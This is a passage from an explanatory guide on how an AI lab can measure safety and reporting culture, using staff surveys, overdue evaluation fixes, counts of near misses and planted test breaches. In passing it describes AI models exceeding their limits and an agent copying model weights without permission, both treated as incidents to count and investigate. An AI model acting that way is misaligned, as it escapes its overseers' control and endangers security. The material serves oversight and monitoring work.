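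The meaning of "don't know" depends on who gives that answer. A recruiter who doesn't know whether people report dangerous models is probably being honest. An evaluator who gives the same answer may never have seen anyone report a problem close to a launch, or may not trust the survey's promise of anonymity. Only 15 of the 300 people who work on models chose "don't know", so those answers matter little here. If 90 had chosen it, the lab would need to interview some of them before drawing any conclusion from the other 210.

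When a question tests what staff know, the lab should count "don't know" as a negative answer. The EU Code's example includes whether staff are aware of the channels for raising concerns, and someone who is unsure whether a channel exists cannot use it. "Don't know" should also count as negative for a statement such as "I know who can stop a model at night", at least for the people who answer alerts.

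### Two indicators beside each score

A survey records what people believe about their colleagues, and those beliefs can be wrong. The lab should therefore compare each score with a leading and a lagging indicator for the same hazard. Britain's safety regulator recommends a similar pair of indicators for each important set of barriers at a chemical plant.

| Target hazard | Positive answers | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
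|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | 94% | Share of repairs from workplace inspections that are overdue | Recordable injuries, including those of contractors |
| Information security | 86% | Share of weaknesses found in mock attacks that remain open past their deadline | Confirmed cases of someone reaching model weights without permission |
| Model behavior | 63% | Share of fixes from model evaluations that are overdue | Confirmed cases of a model exceeding its limits, sorted by severity |

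The leading indicator for model behavior should be defined so that a team can't lower it without fixing the model. Suppose evaluations before a release identified 40 fixes due this quarter, and 14 are late. The indicator is then 14 ÷ 40, or 35 percent, but the team could quickly bring it to zero by moving the deadlines or marking the late fixes as done. The lab should therefore count a fix as late from its original deadline, even if someone has extended it, and as done only when a new test shows that the model no longer has the problem.

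The lagging indicator should include cases in which nobody was harmed. The European Commission's chapter defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Under the chapter, a company reporting a serious incident to the authorities should include any patterns it knows of, such as combined data on near misses. A company that counts only cases of harm would not have these data.

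Some events fall under two hazards. The same chapter's definition of insider threats covers AI models as well as people, so an agent that copies a model's weights without permission is both a security failure and a model exceeding its limits. The lab can count the event under both hazards because it never adds their scores together.

### When reported cases rise

The number of reported cases is the number of actual cases multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose models at the invented lab exceeded their limits 100 times last year and staff reported 20 percent of these cases, which gives 20 reports. This year there were 80 cases and staff reported half of them, which gives 40 reports. Reports doubled even though actual cases fell by a fifth. A director who saw only the reports might punish the team for reporting a larger share of its cases.

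The EU Code partly supports the more favorable reading of a rise in reports. One of its examples of a healthy risk culture is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts on the reports appropriately. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, California's SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel for concerns about catastrophic risk and monthly updates to the person who raised one. A lab covered by the law could therefore track both how many of these reports it received and how many led to a decision.

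To check whether reporting has improved, the lab can plant fake breaches in the records that staff review and count how many they report. If staff report 10 of 20 planted breaches, the reporting rate is about 50 percent, and 40 real reports suggest about 80 real cases. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 staged cases, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent, which means between about 55 and 147 real cases. Staged breaches may also be easier to spot than real ones. The lab should tell staff that it runs such tests, because hiding them may reduce the trust that the lab is trying to measure.

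The lab can also look at who noticed each case first. If employees are finding more of the cases and outsiders fewer, reporting has probably improved. Severity is also informative, because people are less likely to overlook or hide a serious breach than a mild one. Better reporting is therefore a less likely explanation for a rise in serious cases, and the lab should assume that its models have become more dangerous until it learns otherwise.

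A low count can be just as misleading. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation disputes at DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, and all three received an F for governance and accountability. An empty record can mean that employees are content, that they are afraid, or that journalists haven't looked, and the public can't tell which. None of the nine companies scored any points for regularly measuring how well its reporting system works, for example by tracking how long investigations take and how often employees who report concerns suffer retaliation. The institute gives zero when it finds no information, so some companies may keep such figures privately.

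For the same reason, the lab should not repeat BP's mistake of tying bonuses to a low number of reported cases. Bonuses for good survey results would be no better, since managers could press their teams to answer favorably.

### When the survey and the indicators disagree

Suppose the invented lab's indicators for model behavior look excellent, with only 2 of 40 fixes overdue and no confirmed cases of a model exceeding its limits. Its managers could easily mistake the 123 worried people for pessimists. If staff keep quiet about problems, as these survey answers suggest, some problems will never become fixes or confirmed cases, and the indicators will look good because of that silence.

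The opposite disagreement is easier to interpret. If 90 percent of staff are confident that people report dangerous models, but a third of the fixes are overdue and breaches are increasing, the lab should rely on the indicators. The staff may be overconfident, like those at BP's Cherry Point refinery. Or they may be right that people report problems, and managers are failing to act on the reports.

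In both cases, the worse result should stand until someone has explained the difference, and the lab should name the person responsible and set a deadline. The EU Code is a useful guide to choosing that person, because it assigns the monitoring of systemic risks to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The head of a team about to launch a model would have too much interest in accepting the better result.

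This policy will produce false alarms. With three measures for each of three hazards, a lab gets nine results. If each has a 10 percent chance of looking bad when nothing is wrong, and the results are independent, at least one will look bad 61 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁹). A lab that stopped all its work whenever two measures disagreed would soon abandon the policy. The lab should investigate before stopping work, unless there is also direct evidence of danger, such as a serious alert that nobody can explain.

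The inquiry can be small. The executive could pick ten recent evaluations, ask the people who ran them, in confidence, what worried them most, and then look for each worry in the list of fixes. If six of the ten worries were never listed, the figure of 2 overdue fixes out of 40 covered only the problems that someone had been willing to write down.
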